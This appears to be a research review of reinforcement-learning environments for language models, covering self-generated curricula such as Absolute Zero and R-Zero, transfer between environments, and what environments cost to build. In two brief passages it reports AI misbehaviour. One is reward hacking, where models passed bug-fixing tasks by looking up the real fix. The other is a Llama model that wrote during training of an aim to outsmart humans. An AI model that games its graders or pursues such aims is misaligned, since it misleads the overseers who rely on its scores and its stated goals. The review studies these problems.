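1 − 2 × |a − ½|

minus a penalty for repetition, and never less than zero. If 20 questions in a batch of 100 are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.2. The two reward rules differ most on hard questions:

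| Share of attempts that succeed (Absolute Zero) or agree (R-Zero) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

After training, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The program keeps the ones where three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree. The Solver trains on these questions, and then the cycle repeats.

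Three rounds of R-Zero raised the average maths score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by about 6.5 points. Its average on broader reasoning tests rose from 26.3 to 31.2, although the abstract gives this gain as 7.5 points, which doesn't match the detailed scores. Training the same model on human-labelled maths problems gave similar maths results. Training with R-Zero first and then on the human-labelled problems improved scores by up to 2.35 points over using those problems alone.

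### How much did the learned curriculum add?

Both teams also tested a version in which the model writing the exercises got no training of its own, so nothing taught it to aim for the right difficulty.

| Starting model and test | Before training | With an untrained question-writer | With a trained question-writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B, coding and maths | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
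| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B, maths | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B, maths | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |

In two of the three cases, most of the gain came without a trained question-writer. Practising on many reasonable problems was enough to help these models a lot.

People's decisions mattered at least as much. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the exercises about predicting outputs, the average fell from 46.8 to 43.3, a bigger drop than leaving the proposer untrained caused. It fell to 43.8 when they stopped showing the proposer earlier exercises and asking it for something different. These are small differences on one model, but they suggest that variety mattered more than precise difficulty, and the variety came partly from instructions that people wrote.

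### Where self-made lessons break down

R-Zero's questions got harder with each round, as intended, but the majority vote that supplied the Solver's training answers became less reliable. Huang and colleagues checked samples of these answers against GPT-4o's, which they treated as always right. The vote matched GPT-4o's answer on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

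The reward rule makes this worse, because when ten answers disagree, the Challenger earns the same reward whether the question is hard, ambiguous or meaningless. The filter removes some bad questions. Without it, the score on the broader reasoning tests fell to 26.7, almost to the model's starting score. Without the repetition penalty, the questions were less varied, and the maths score dropped from 49.1 to 45.8 as a result.

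Continuing for longer didn't help either. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds, reaching 49.1, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. AlphaZero didn't have this problem, because the rules of chess determine who has won no matter how strong the players become.

Python gives Absolute Zero a similar protection, since a program's output is right by definition. But running a program doesn't show whether the exercise is worth doing. Multiplying two long numbers by hand is hard and has an exact answer, and the model may solve it about a quarter of the time. The exercise would then earn a high reward even if the model learned little beyond multiplication, so the proposer needs something besides this reward to keep its exercises varied.

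The starting model also limits how much the process can improve it. With Absolute Zero, coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2, slightly less than it gained from training on human-selected problems. On exercises like the ones it practised, the 3-billion-parameter coding model stopped improving after about 200 training steps, while the two larger coding models kept improving.

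AlphaZero began with random weights, but these language models had already been pre-trained, so "zero data" means something different here. The 7-billion-parameter coding model's maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 with Absolute Zero, but the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B already scored 37.0. Some of the gain may have come from learning to use maths the model had already learned in pre-training.

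Most of this work uses problems that have a definite answer, and Huang and colleagues say their method is hard to apply to creative writing or dialogue. *J-Zero* (2026) describes tasks without checkable answers as much less explored. To cover them as well, it adds a third model that judges answers and trains alongside the other two. The method relies on predefined preference pairs, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better.

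Letting a model choose its own exercises also creates a safety risk, because people may never review them. During training with Absolute Zero, the Llama model once wrote that its aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that such systems still need human oversight, even if people no longer write the problems.

### What people still supply

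These methods take over the order of the lessons and often the writing of individual tasks. People still provide most of the rest:

| System | Rules or simulator | Reward | Demonstrations | Task order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules of each game | Win, draw or loss | None | Opponent improves with the learner | Beat the strongest programs in three games |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | Result plus points set by hand | None | Opponent improves with the learner | Beat the world champions |
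| Robot hand | Simulated hand and cube | Progress on each turn, with a penalty for drops | None | Ranges widen automatically | Solved a real cube |
| VPT | Minecraft with mouse and keyboard | Points for items on the way | 70,000 hours of video | Imitation, then RL | Made diamond tools |
| DreamerV3 | Simplified Minecraft | One point for each of twelve items | None | Set by the game's rules | Found diamonds |
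| *RLVE* | 400 problem generators | 400 graders | None at this stage | Range moves up at 90% | Gained 3.37 points |
| Absolute Zero | Python and three exercise types | Agreement with Python | One trivial program | Proposer aims at hard but solvable exercises | Gained 10.2 points from a 7B coding model |
| R-Zero | None | Agreement with the majority vote | None at this stage | Challenger aims at 50% agreement | Gained about 6.5 points in maths, then declined |

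R-Zero comes closest to removing human design, and it is also the one whose grader got worse during training. The others all depend on something outside the model to check whether an attempt worked.

How much work this saves depends on how many skills can share the same simulator and grader. Python can check an almost unlimited variety of programming exercises, so people design very little for each one. In *RLVE*, they had to write a new generator and grader for every type of problem. (A language model can also write a simulator, or play the part of one, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey the ways of doing so.)

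Pivot tables could work much like the calculus exercise. A program would create a clean table of sales and calculate the totals, so the correct answers are known from the start. It would then misspell some regions, delete a few labels that can be inferred from the other columns, and give the model the result. The program can add more rows and errors as the model's pass rate rises. One such generator could replace thousands of handmade tasks, but somebody has to know what goes wrong in real sales records, such as misspelt regions. If nobody includes duplicate invoices, the model can reach the highest level without ever handling one.

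The biologist's slides are much less suited to an automatic curriculum. No program can generate new slides with known answers unless somebody first builds a realistic simulation of that laboratory's cells and stains. Training on a majority vote among the model's own guesses would only reinforce the answers it already tends to give about macrophages. The biologist would have to label a set of slides herself before an automatic curriculum could select which ones the model practises on first.

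## Does training in some environments improve skills that nobody built an environment for?

An automatic curriculum chooses which tasks a model practises, but the model still needs an environment to practise them in. If Amodei's comparison with GPT-2 is right, training in enough varied environments will also improve skills that nobody built an environment for. How much a skill improves depends on how different it is from what the model practised.

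Take a model that has learned to make pivot tables in a copy of Excel. Its next job might be any of these:

- a new task in a known environment, such as a loan schedule in the same copy of Excel
- a new environment of the same kind, such as an unfamiliar accounts program that also holds records the model can look up and change
- a new domain, such as competition maths or repairing a web server
- work without a clear grader, such as advising a manager on what the sales figures mean

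In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue that developers need many environments with different rules, because extra tasks in one environment mainly improve skill under that environment's rules. These rules cover what actions the model can take, how the world responds, what the model sees and what feedback it receives. A new task changes only the goal, the constraints, the starting point or the test of success. This is a position paper, so evidence for the claim has to come from other work.

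### New tasks in a known environment

The spreadsheet and Manufactoria experiments already showed this kind of transfer.

A difference in difficulty can still limit how much training on one set of problems helps with another. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs for synthetic problems, most of them easy. When the model was tested on a separate set of coding problems, it improved mostly on the easy ones, and its score on medium problems fell. Training only on medium problems gave better results on both medium and hard problems than training only on easy ones. Adding more problems of the same kind made little difference, as progress levelled off early with both 25,000 and 81,000 real contest problems.

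### How language models build environments

To test transfer to new environments, researchers need a lot of them, and they now have language models do most of the building. *Agent-World* (2026), by researchers at Renmin University of China and the technology company ByteDance, describes one such pipeline. For an online shop, it would work roughly like this:

1. The pipeline picks a theme. Its themes come from listings of real software services, tool documentation and companies' product specifications.
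2. A research agent searches the web for relevant data and organises it into a database, here of products and orders. It repeats the search to make the database larger and more complex.
3. A coding agent writes tools that read or change the database, such as one that finds an order and one that issues a refund. It also writes tests for each tool. A tool stays if it runs and passes more than half of its tests.
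4. A program links tools that depend on each other. The refund tool needs an order number, for instance, which the search tool supplies. The program then takes a random walk along these links to get a chain of tool calls.
5. The pipeline runs the chain and records the result as the correct answer. A language model writes a request that leads to this answer without naming any tools.
6. An agent attempts the task five times, and the task stays if at least two attempts reach a consistent answer.

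During training, a model grades each attempt at these tasks against a rubric, and an attempt scores 1 only if it meets every criterion. For tasks that need loops or conditions, a language model instead writes one Python program that solves the task and another that checks the answer or the final state of the database. The finished collection has 1,978 environments and 19,822 tools.

These checks are fairly loose. The pipeline keeps a tool that fails four of its ten tests, and the agent that wrote the tool also wrote the tests. The five attempts filter out many broken tasks, but also many hard ones. If the agent solves a task 20% of the time, it has only a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in five attempts, so the pipeline favours tasks that existing models can already do.

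Yet when the team gave the finished tasks to a strong ByteDance model, it solved most of them only once in ten attempts. An agent with that success rate would get a task through the filter only about 8% of the time. The team may have made the tasks harder after filtering, or the graders may reject some good answers.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, conclude that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that researchers have done much less on measuring how varied, complex or realistic environments are. A count of 1,978 environments therefore says little about how many different things a model can learn from them. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring the difference between two environments E and E′ by

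d(E, E′) = the largest value, over all ways of acting π, of D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′))

Here z is the record of the model's observations, actions and feedback over a fixed number of steps, P gives the probability of each possible record, and D is a distance between the two sets of probabilities. If d is zero, the model can't tell the environments apart by acting in them, even if their code is different.

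### New environments of the same kind

*Agent-World* trained versions of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. It tested the models on four areas from public benchmarks: working with a Postgres database, searching the web, carrying out a series of requests with tools, and airline customer service. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. It rose most between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, then more slowly after that.

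Half of this rise comes from web search, which went from 7% to 47%. The Postgres result is also the best of the five parts of MCP-Mark, a benchmark that tests models on realistic software services:

| Part of MCP-Mark | Untrained Qwen3-8B | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Postgres database | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| File system | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| GitHub | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Notion | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Web browser | 4.0% | 4.0% |

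So after practising in nearly 2,000 environments, the model still failed more than 95% of the GitHub, Notion and browser tasks. The choice of test areas didn't always flatter the method, though. Airline service improved by 13.5 points, less than the other two areas of the customer-service benchmark, τ²-Bench. (The published average for that benchmark, 61.8%, seems to leave out the airline score. With it, the average is 54.6%, against 26.2% before training.)

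Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, asked whether training environments have to resemble the test. They generated 191 environments and compared their topic and tool descriptions with those in the multi-turn part of BFCL, a tool-use benchmark. They then trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on the most similar half and another on the least similar half. Both copies did much better than the untrained model, with little difference between them.

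This is good evidence that the topic doesn't matter much. But even the least similar half consisted of simulated databases that the model operated by calling functions, as in the test. The model also learned by imitating a stronger model's attempts, so the result may not hold for RL.

A gap in what the model practised mattered more. Some BFCL tasks leave out a tool the model needs, and it has to ask the user for help. The training data had no examples of this. After imitation training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on ordinary tasks rose from 32% to 47%, while its score on the tasks with missing tools went from 33.5% to 33%. (The 4-billion-parameter model did improve slightly on them, from 20% to 24%.)

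In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used only 85 environments and 2,575 tasks. They also trained models on random subsets of 50 and 75 environments, and the BFCL score rose with each increase at all three model sizes. The step from 50 to 75 gained more than the step from 75 to 85, which they describe as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would be smaller even if every environment helped equally. The smaller subsets probably also contained fewer tasks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of variety from the effect of more practice.

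Scores from different papers are a poor way to decide which collection is best. Three teams tested both the untrained Qwen3-8B and the version trained by Song and colleagues on the multi-turn part of BFCL:

| Source of the scores | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 28.9% | 41.9% | 13.0 |
| *Agent-World* | 35.4% | 47.1% | 11.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | 41.3% | 51.9% | 10.6 |

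The starting scores differ by more than 12 points because the teams ran the test differently, and one used a later version of the benchmark. The gains differ by only about 2 points, which makes the improvement quite credible.

Better quality can evidently make up for some of a collection's smaller size. In Xu and colleagues' own comparison, their collection beat the larger one on the 4-billion-parameter model (48.5% to 45.0%) but lost to it on the 8-billion-parameter model (49.0% to 51.9%).

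Training can also lower scores. After training on the 85 environments, the 8-billion-parameter model's airline score rose from 32% to 44%, but its telecoms score fell from 21.9% to 13.2%. The telecoms score also fell at the other two model sizes. The seven training domains included travel and commerce but not telecoms, which might explain the difference. The telecoms tests are also unusual in requiring the customer to act, for example by restarting a phone. Such a drop isn't inevitable, because the *Agent-World* model improved from 18.0% to 50.9% on telecoms.

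### When names and rules change

Trained agents can fail when a familiar environment changes even slightly. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tested this by training agents on recorded demonstrations and then renaming the actions. Training made the agents better at the task, but they often kept using the old names even after the environment reported that those actions were invalid. Untrained agents almost never did this.

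RL helps models adapt to some changes in their tools and rules. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) compares it with supervised training on demonstrations. The RL model was better at switching from a practised sequence of steps to a new tool that combined them, and at following a changed calculation rule. But both models did much worse when the researchers reversed the order in which two tools had to run. They often acted as if the old order still applied, even though the documentation stated the new one.

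Suppose a model has practised in shops that issue a refund and then ask a manager to approve it, and it now works for a shop that requires approval first. The topic, database and tools can all be the same, but the model has to read the shop's policy and change the order of its steps. Patel thinks local procedures like this are a large part of what workers learn on the job.

### New domains

Sancaktar and colleagues tested whether training on a wider variety of coding exercises would help a model with maths. They used three types of exercise based on those in Absolute Zero (writing a program, finding an input and predicting an output) and added a fourth, in which the model looks for an input that makes a program fail a test. One copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 20,000 program-writing exercises, and another trained on 5,000 exercises of each type.

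The copy with four types did better on maths, which neither copy had practised. On new coding problems, it did slightly worse with one attempt per problem but better with ten. This is the best-controlled experiment on variety here, because both copies had the same number of exercises and started RL without demonstrations. By contrast, when the researchers added 20,000 program-writing exercises to 25,000 real contest problems, Qwen3-8B's maths scores stayed about the same or fell slightly.

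The result might be due to practice at predicting a program's output rather than to variety. That task requires working through steps to a single value, as a maths test does, and the other copy practised only writing programs. Training on each type of task alone would show whether the mixture helped or one type produced most of the improvement.

Studies of maths and code disagree about which helps which:

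- In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), RL on either subject improved the other. The researchers credit greater attention to detail and more consistent use of earlier reasoning.
- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that maths training helped with puzzles but hurt coding.
- In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several candidate answers. Practice on maths answers helped them choose between programs, but practice on programs gave little help with maths.

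The choice of model may explain some of this. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training a Qwen3 model and a Gemma-3 model with RL on the same maths data. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Knowing the training data is therefore not enough to predict how maths practice will affect coding.

How much broad training helps also seems to depend on pre-training. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), maths, code and science improved when the model trained on other subjects. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when the model trained on them directly. The researchers think that pre-training covers maths, code and science well, so RL on almost anything can draw out what the model already knows. If so, broad training helps least with the skills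 the model knows least about, which are also the most likely to need an environment. These would include the biologist's slides and perhaps pivot tables. However, training on all the subjects together worked as well as or better than training on one.

Agents show the same mixture of gains and losses. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers trained each agent in one environment and tested it in others that required different knowledge and actions. For 7-billion-parameter models, scores in the unfamiliar environments rose by about 3.4 points on average, but individual results varied widely. Training on answering questions with a search engine raised the score in a simulated online shop by 18.5 points, while training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered the shop score from 28.6 to 10.3.

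*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also reports that RL in one environment often lowered success in others. The amount of planning the training environment required helped explain how well an agent kept its other skills. A developer who wants broad improvement therefore has to choose environments carefully. Training on a larger collection of environments can also make some skills worse. The *Agent-World* team found that the 8-billion-parameter model from Song and colleagues did worse than the untrained Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of software and command-line work, while the *Agent-World* model improved on both.

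A general working habit may transfer better than knowledge of a subject. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), a model practised solving maths problems over several turns with comments from a teacher model. Afterwards, its first answers to coding problems were about as good as before, but it improved them more during a conversation. It had become better at using feedback, which is useful in almost any job.

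### Work without a clear grader

All of these tests have graders, so none directly measures work without one. A judging model can score such work, but the overview *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* explains that a judge is easier to exploit than a program. *Agent-World* used a judge for some of its training tasks, but each of those had a reference answer.

Practice on gradable tasks could improve the gradable parts of work that has no training environment of its own. For example, a model that advises a manager first has to find the right sales figures, and practice with databases should help it do so. That may not make its advice better. To find out, researchers could have experienced managers compare the model's advice from before and after training, without telling them which is which.

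### Other explanations for the gains

The four main experiments varied different things:

| Study | What differed between runs | Training method | Transfer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent-World* | 0 to 1,978 environments | Demonstrations, then RL | New environments of the same kind |
| Song and colleagues | Most similar or least similar half | Demonstrations | New environments of the same kind |
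| Xu and colleagues | 50, 75 or 85 environments | Demonstrations, then RL | New environments of the same kind |
| Sancaktar and colleagues | One or four types of exercise, 20,000 in total | RL | A new domain |

The tests often look like the training. In both, the model typically gets a list of functions, a simulated database and a request from a user. Song and colleagues took their themes from existing collections of tool-use tasks. Some of the themes in *Agent-World* came from listings of services that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to software, and MCP-Mark tests models on such services. A model could improve a lot on these tests just by getting used to the format.

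Some of the improvement may also come from imitating a stronger model. Before RL on 5,000 tasks, the *Agent-World* models were trained to imitate 40,000 attempts by a ByteDance model. The scaling test starts from the original Qwen3-8B, which had neither kind of training and scored 18.4%. The rise to 38.5% therefore includes any gain from imitation, and the test doesn't show how large that gain was.

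Song and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also ran RL without demonstrations, with smaller gains on the multi-turn part of BFCL:

| Model | RL alone | Demonstrations, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 1.7 billion parameters | +2.4 | +13.3 |
| Song and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | +8.7 | +13.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, 1.7 billion parameters | +1.6 | +11.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | +3.1 | +7.8 |

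With RL alone, the 8-billion-parameter model of Xu and colleagues also got worse at customer service, falling from 32.3% to 29.1%.

The same problem affects command-line work. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes Endless Terminals, a project that generates tasks such as repairing a broken web service. RL on these tasks barely improved a small model's performance on a human-made benchmark unless the model had first learned from demonstrations. More generally, according to the overview, a model can improve much more on synthetic tasks than on human-made ones, because the synthetic version of a skill may be too simple.

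Changes in formatting can look like changes in skill. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, training on code made a base model format its answers to other questions less consistently, so the grader missed some correct answers and the model scored lower than it should have. Scores can also overstate a gain in skill, as with the NVIDIA model whose puzzle scores rose partly because it learned where to write the answer. Researchers can check for both problems by reading a sample of the rejected answers.

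Commercial models are also weak evidence because their training data is secret. In the *Agent-World* tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 47.8% on GitHub tasks and 42.9% on Notion tasks, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored about 4%. GPT-5.2's higher scores might come from its size, from broad training, or from environments built for those two products, and only broad training would support the claim about breadth.

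### How much breadth can replace

For software that works in similar ways, these results support Amodei's view. A developer probably doesn't need a separate environment for every shop, airline or booking system, because training on a few hundred varied ones improves performance on others the model has never seen. The case is much weaker for new domains, where the average gain was small in one study and scores often fell. The GitHub and Notion results also suggest that some individual products may need their own environments. Larger models may transfer more, but these experiments tested none above 14 billion parameters except a 32-billion-parameter model in the code study.

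To say that breadth replaces separate lessons, researchers would also have to compare it with those lessons. They could calculate

share replaced = (score after broad training − starting score) ÷ (score after direct training − starting score)

Suppose a model scores 10% on tasks in some accounting software. Training in an environment built for that software raises its score to 60%, while training in many other environments raises it to 30%. The broad training then produces a 20-point gain, which is 40% of the 50-point gain from the software's own environment. None of the four main experiments makes this comparison, so they show that broad training helps but not how many purpose-built environments it could replace.

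For a clean test, researchers would choose the held-out software and domains before anyone generated the training environments, and remove any training environment that shared their tools, data layout or procedures. People who hadn't seen the training tasks would write the test. Every run would use the same number of tasks and attempts, so that only the number of environments changed. Extra runs with demonstrations alone, RL alone and practice only in the answer format would show how much each contributed. The starting model should have public training data, as OLMo-2 does, so that researchers can check whether the data already contained tasks similar to those in the test.

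Zhang and colleagues recommend changing one part of an environment at a time, such as the actions or the feedback. For the held-out accounts software, researchers could rename the buttons in one version, reverse the approval procedure in another and hide some records in a third. If the share replaced stayed near 40% with the renamed buttons but fell to zero with the reversed procedure, the developer would know to vary procedures in the next batch of environments.

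## What does it cost to build environments for every skill, and how long would it take?

If broad training did not replace any purpose-built environments, a company would have to build or buy one for every skill. People in the industry have quoted enough prices to roughly estimate the cost.

### How people make and test an environment

Barber and Denain spoke to nine people at environment startups and AI labs and got written answers from nine more. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe much the same process for the research firm SemiAnalysis. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster.)

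To make a training environment for filing expense reports, for example, software engineers first build a copy of the accounting program. People who know the work then write the tasks, expected answers and marking rules. A founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the field and skill at prompting matter more for this than knowledge of machine learning.

A model then attempts each task many times. If every attempt fails, the task may be too hard for that model or impossible. One founder would not trust such a task until a second expert had solved it without seeing the answer.

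If some attempts succeed, somebody has to check that the model did the work. Models have passed bug-fixing tasks by looking up the real fix in a later version of the same code. This is called reward hacking, and the people interviewed consistently named it a top concern. Closing the loopholes takes many rounds of changes.

Labs also want tasks that vary in difficulty. One person suggested mixing tasks that the model passes 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, and dropping each one once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The 0% tasks become useful after the model has learned from the others. Labs mostly use the tasks for RL, but they also keep successful attempts as demonstrations for other stages of training.

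Coding tasks need less of this labour because programmers have already recorded many problems and their fixes. One public pipeline that Kourabi and Patel describe starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A language model works out how to install each project, and a program then keeps the task only if some of the project's tests fail before the real fix and pass after it. This leaves 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the original 450,000.

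### Prices and spending

Barber and Denain collected most of these prices, and the website figure comes from SemiAnalysis:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Typical task | $200–2,000 |
| Unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

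With enough tasks, an environment's tasks cost more than its software. For example, a $300,000 copy of Slack with 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each costs $1.3 million, more than three-quarters of which is for the tasks.

Task prices are high because experts are expensive. Dagens PS's Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* puts the average rate at the firm Mercor at $111 an hour, so $1,000 buys about nine hours of work. But PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reported in October 2026 that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

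Total spending is harder to estimate because most figures come from leaks and combine environments with other expert work. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. ForkLog put OpenAI's planned spending on experts and environments at about $1 billion for 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's total research and development spending in 2025 at about $19 billion. If both figures are right, experts and environments accounted for about 5% of that total.

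The suppliers have grown quickly since then. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that by August 2026 Mercor's gross revenue was running at $2 billion a year, Handshake's at over $1 billion and Micro1's at $500 million. Much of this pays for work such as grading models' answers, but the share that goes to RL seems to be rising. A product head at Scale AI said in February 2026 that RL made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably under a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

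### Why a bad task costs more than its price

A lab pays for a task once, then pays for computation every time a model attempts it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the computation like this:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $7.50 per attempt

$7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 training runs = $2,400 over the life of the task

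The $15 is what customers paid for output from xAI's model Grok 4. The 500,000 tokens per attempt is a forecast. Attempts at the most advanced tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, and Erdil and colleagues expected them to become five times as long within a year. At 100,000 tokens, the cost over the life of a task is $480 instead of $2,400.

They conclude that a lab wastes money if it saves on tasks. To see why, suppose that 40% of $100 tasks are sound and 90% of $1,000 tasks are (both percentages are invented). With $2,400 of computation on every task, each sound one costs

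cheap tasks: ($100 + $2,400) ÷ 0.4 = $6,250

expensive tasks: ($1,000 + $2,400) ÷ 0.9 ≈ $3,800

If computation costs only $100 per task, the cheap ones are the better deal, at $500 compared with about $1,200. So the argument depends on the actual cost of computation.

It also depends on what is wrong with the bad tasks. If a task is impossible, every attempt scores zero, so the lab can drop it after one batch. If a model can get full marks by cheating, the scores go up and the run appears to be working. The lab may then use the task for all five runs, and training reinforces the cheating each time.

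Erdil and colleagues predicted that labs would soon spend a few thousand dollars on each task. They work at Mechanize, which sells environments, so they benefit if labs pay more. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard about some months later were still below the predicted amount.

Ryan Greenblatt objected in an online discussion that customers can easily pay three times what computation costs the lab, which would reduce $2,400 to $800. He found it more plausible that labs would pay this much for some high-quality environments than for typical ones. He also expected labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on computation for RL, because an existing industry can sell them more computation, while there is no equally quick way to get more environments built.

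### Experts, managers and graders

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says labs want three to four times as much expert work as the company can supply, according to Dagens PS. But one founder told Barber and Denain that it's hard to manage experts and check their work, and not very hard to find them. Contractors may have a language model write the tasks, for instance, so somebody has to read what they submit. Another founder's revenue was limited by how fast the company could add tasks without letting the quality drop.

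A lab researcher complained that most people who clone websites for training have an AI write buggy, useless copies. Each task also needs its own check that the agent took the right actions and produced the right output. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) calls this checking the bottleneck in building environments by hand.

### Ten thousand years of tasks

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates how much practice material a lab would need if it spent as much computation on RL as leading labs spend on pre-training. The estimate starts from DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 maths problems. A person would need 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without a break, to solve them at five minutes each.

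DeepSeek-R1's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The estimate's target is 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many. If the model still makes the same number of attempts at each problem, it needs a thousand times as much material, or about 6,000 years' worth. The final estimate is given only as on the order of 10,000 years, because nobody knows how many attempts future runs will make per task.

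This number is easy to misread. It measures how long people would take to do all the tasks once, and building them could take more or less time than that. Also, the calculation uses years of 8,760 hours, more than four times as long as a normal working year. The total is 87.6 million hours, and the number of tasks depends on how long each one is:

| Time a person needs per task | Tasks needed | Cost at $1,000 per task |
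|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 1.05 billion | about $1 trillion |
| 1 hour | 87.6 million | $88 billion |
| 40 hours | 2.2 million | $2.2 billion |

A week-long task usually takes more effort to write than a five-minute one, so a flat price per task isn't realistic. But although a 40-hour week is 480 times as long as five minutes, the longer task may not take 480 times the effort to write, especially if its answer already exists.

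Barnett and colleagues propose a method they call replication training, which uses answers that already exist. The model gets a detailed description of an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves identically. The grader runs both programs and compares their behavior. A small encryption tool would be a good start, followed by websites, professional software and games. Labs could draw on the huge amount of software already on the internet.

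They admit that thorough tests still take a lot of engineering, and that programmers rarely have to copy a program exactly. They also doubt that replication alone would make a model good at management or at planning outside software. The method can't be used for most office work, because there is no original for a program to compare with a consultant's advice or a manager's decision.

Models have since become very good at this sort of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes two large software projects in which AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, and reports that models are especially good at replacing existing software. It attributes this to an agent's ability to write its own tests and keep improving the program until it passes them. This fits Mechanize's prediction, but it doesn't show that labs trained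 the models by replication.

### A made-up budget

For one occupation, the cost is

software + number of tasks × (price per task + computation per task)

Suppose an accountant uses five simple programs, which a vendor can copy for $20,000 each, and one complex product, which costs $300,000 to copy. Copying all the software then costs $400,000. Each task costs $1,000 to write and $2,400 in computation. Nobody knows how many tasks a model would need. Kourabi and Patel say that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, so the table includes numbers above and below that.

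Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* takes its list of occupations from O*NET, the US government's database of jobs. It counts 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks, or about 20 tasks per occupation. Each of those tasks is a broad duty that would need many training tasks.

| Training tasks per occupation | One occupation, building only | One occupation, with computation | All 923, building only | All 923, with computation |
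|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.4 million | $3.8 million | $1.3 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 10,000 | $10.4 million | $34.4 million | $9.6 billion | $31.8 billion |
| 100,000 | $100.4 million | $340.4 million | $92.7 billion | $314 billion |

The number of tasks per occupation affects the total far more than any other factor. Raising it from 1,000 to 100,000 multiplies the total by about 90. With 10,000 tasks per occupation, the total is $24 billion at a task price of $200 and $41 billion at $2,000. Copying all six programs as faithfully as Slack would add only $1.3 billion. If computation cost $1,000 per task instead of $2,400, the total would be $18.8 billion.

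The number of tasks is also the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on transfer. If tasks that most jobs share, such as reading email and filling in spreadsheets, made up half of every occupation's tasks, a company could write them once and save almost half the money.

The $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed would buy a million tasks at $1,000 each, or about 1,100 per occupation, which is close to the first row. Even the amount in the last row is small compared with the roughly $18 trillion a year that US workers earn in total, according to Mechanize. So a company could justify spending that much if the result automated a good part of the work. But the budget covers only the cost of the tasks, and even 100,000 of them might not be enough to teach a model the job. O*NET also includes many manual jobs, such as roofing, that nobody can learn in a copy of an office program.

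### Would it take a decade?

The writers of accounting tasks don't have to wait for the writers of legal tasks to finish, so the time depends mostly on how many people work at once. Mercor's website says that it pays experts over $4 million a day, according to Dagens PS. At $111 an hour, that is about 36,000 hours of work. If each task takes eight hours, a workforce of that size would need

- about 7 months for 1,000 tasks per occupation
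- about 5.6 years for 10,000
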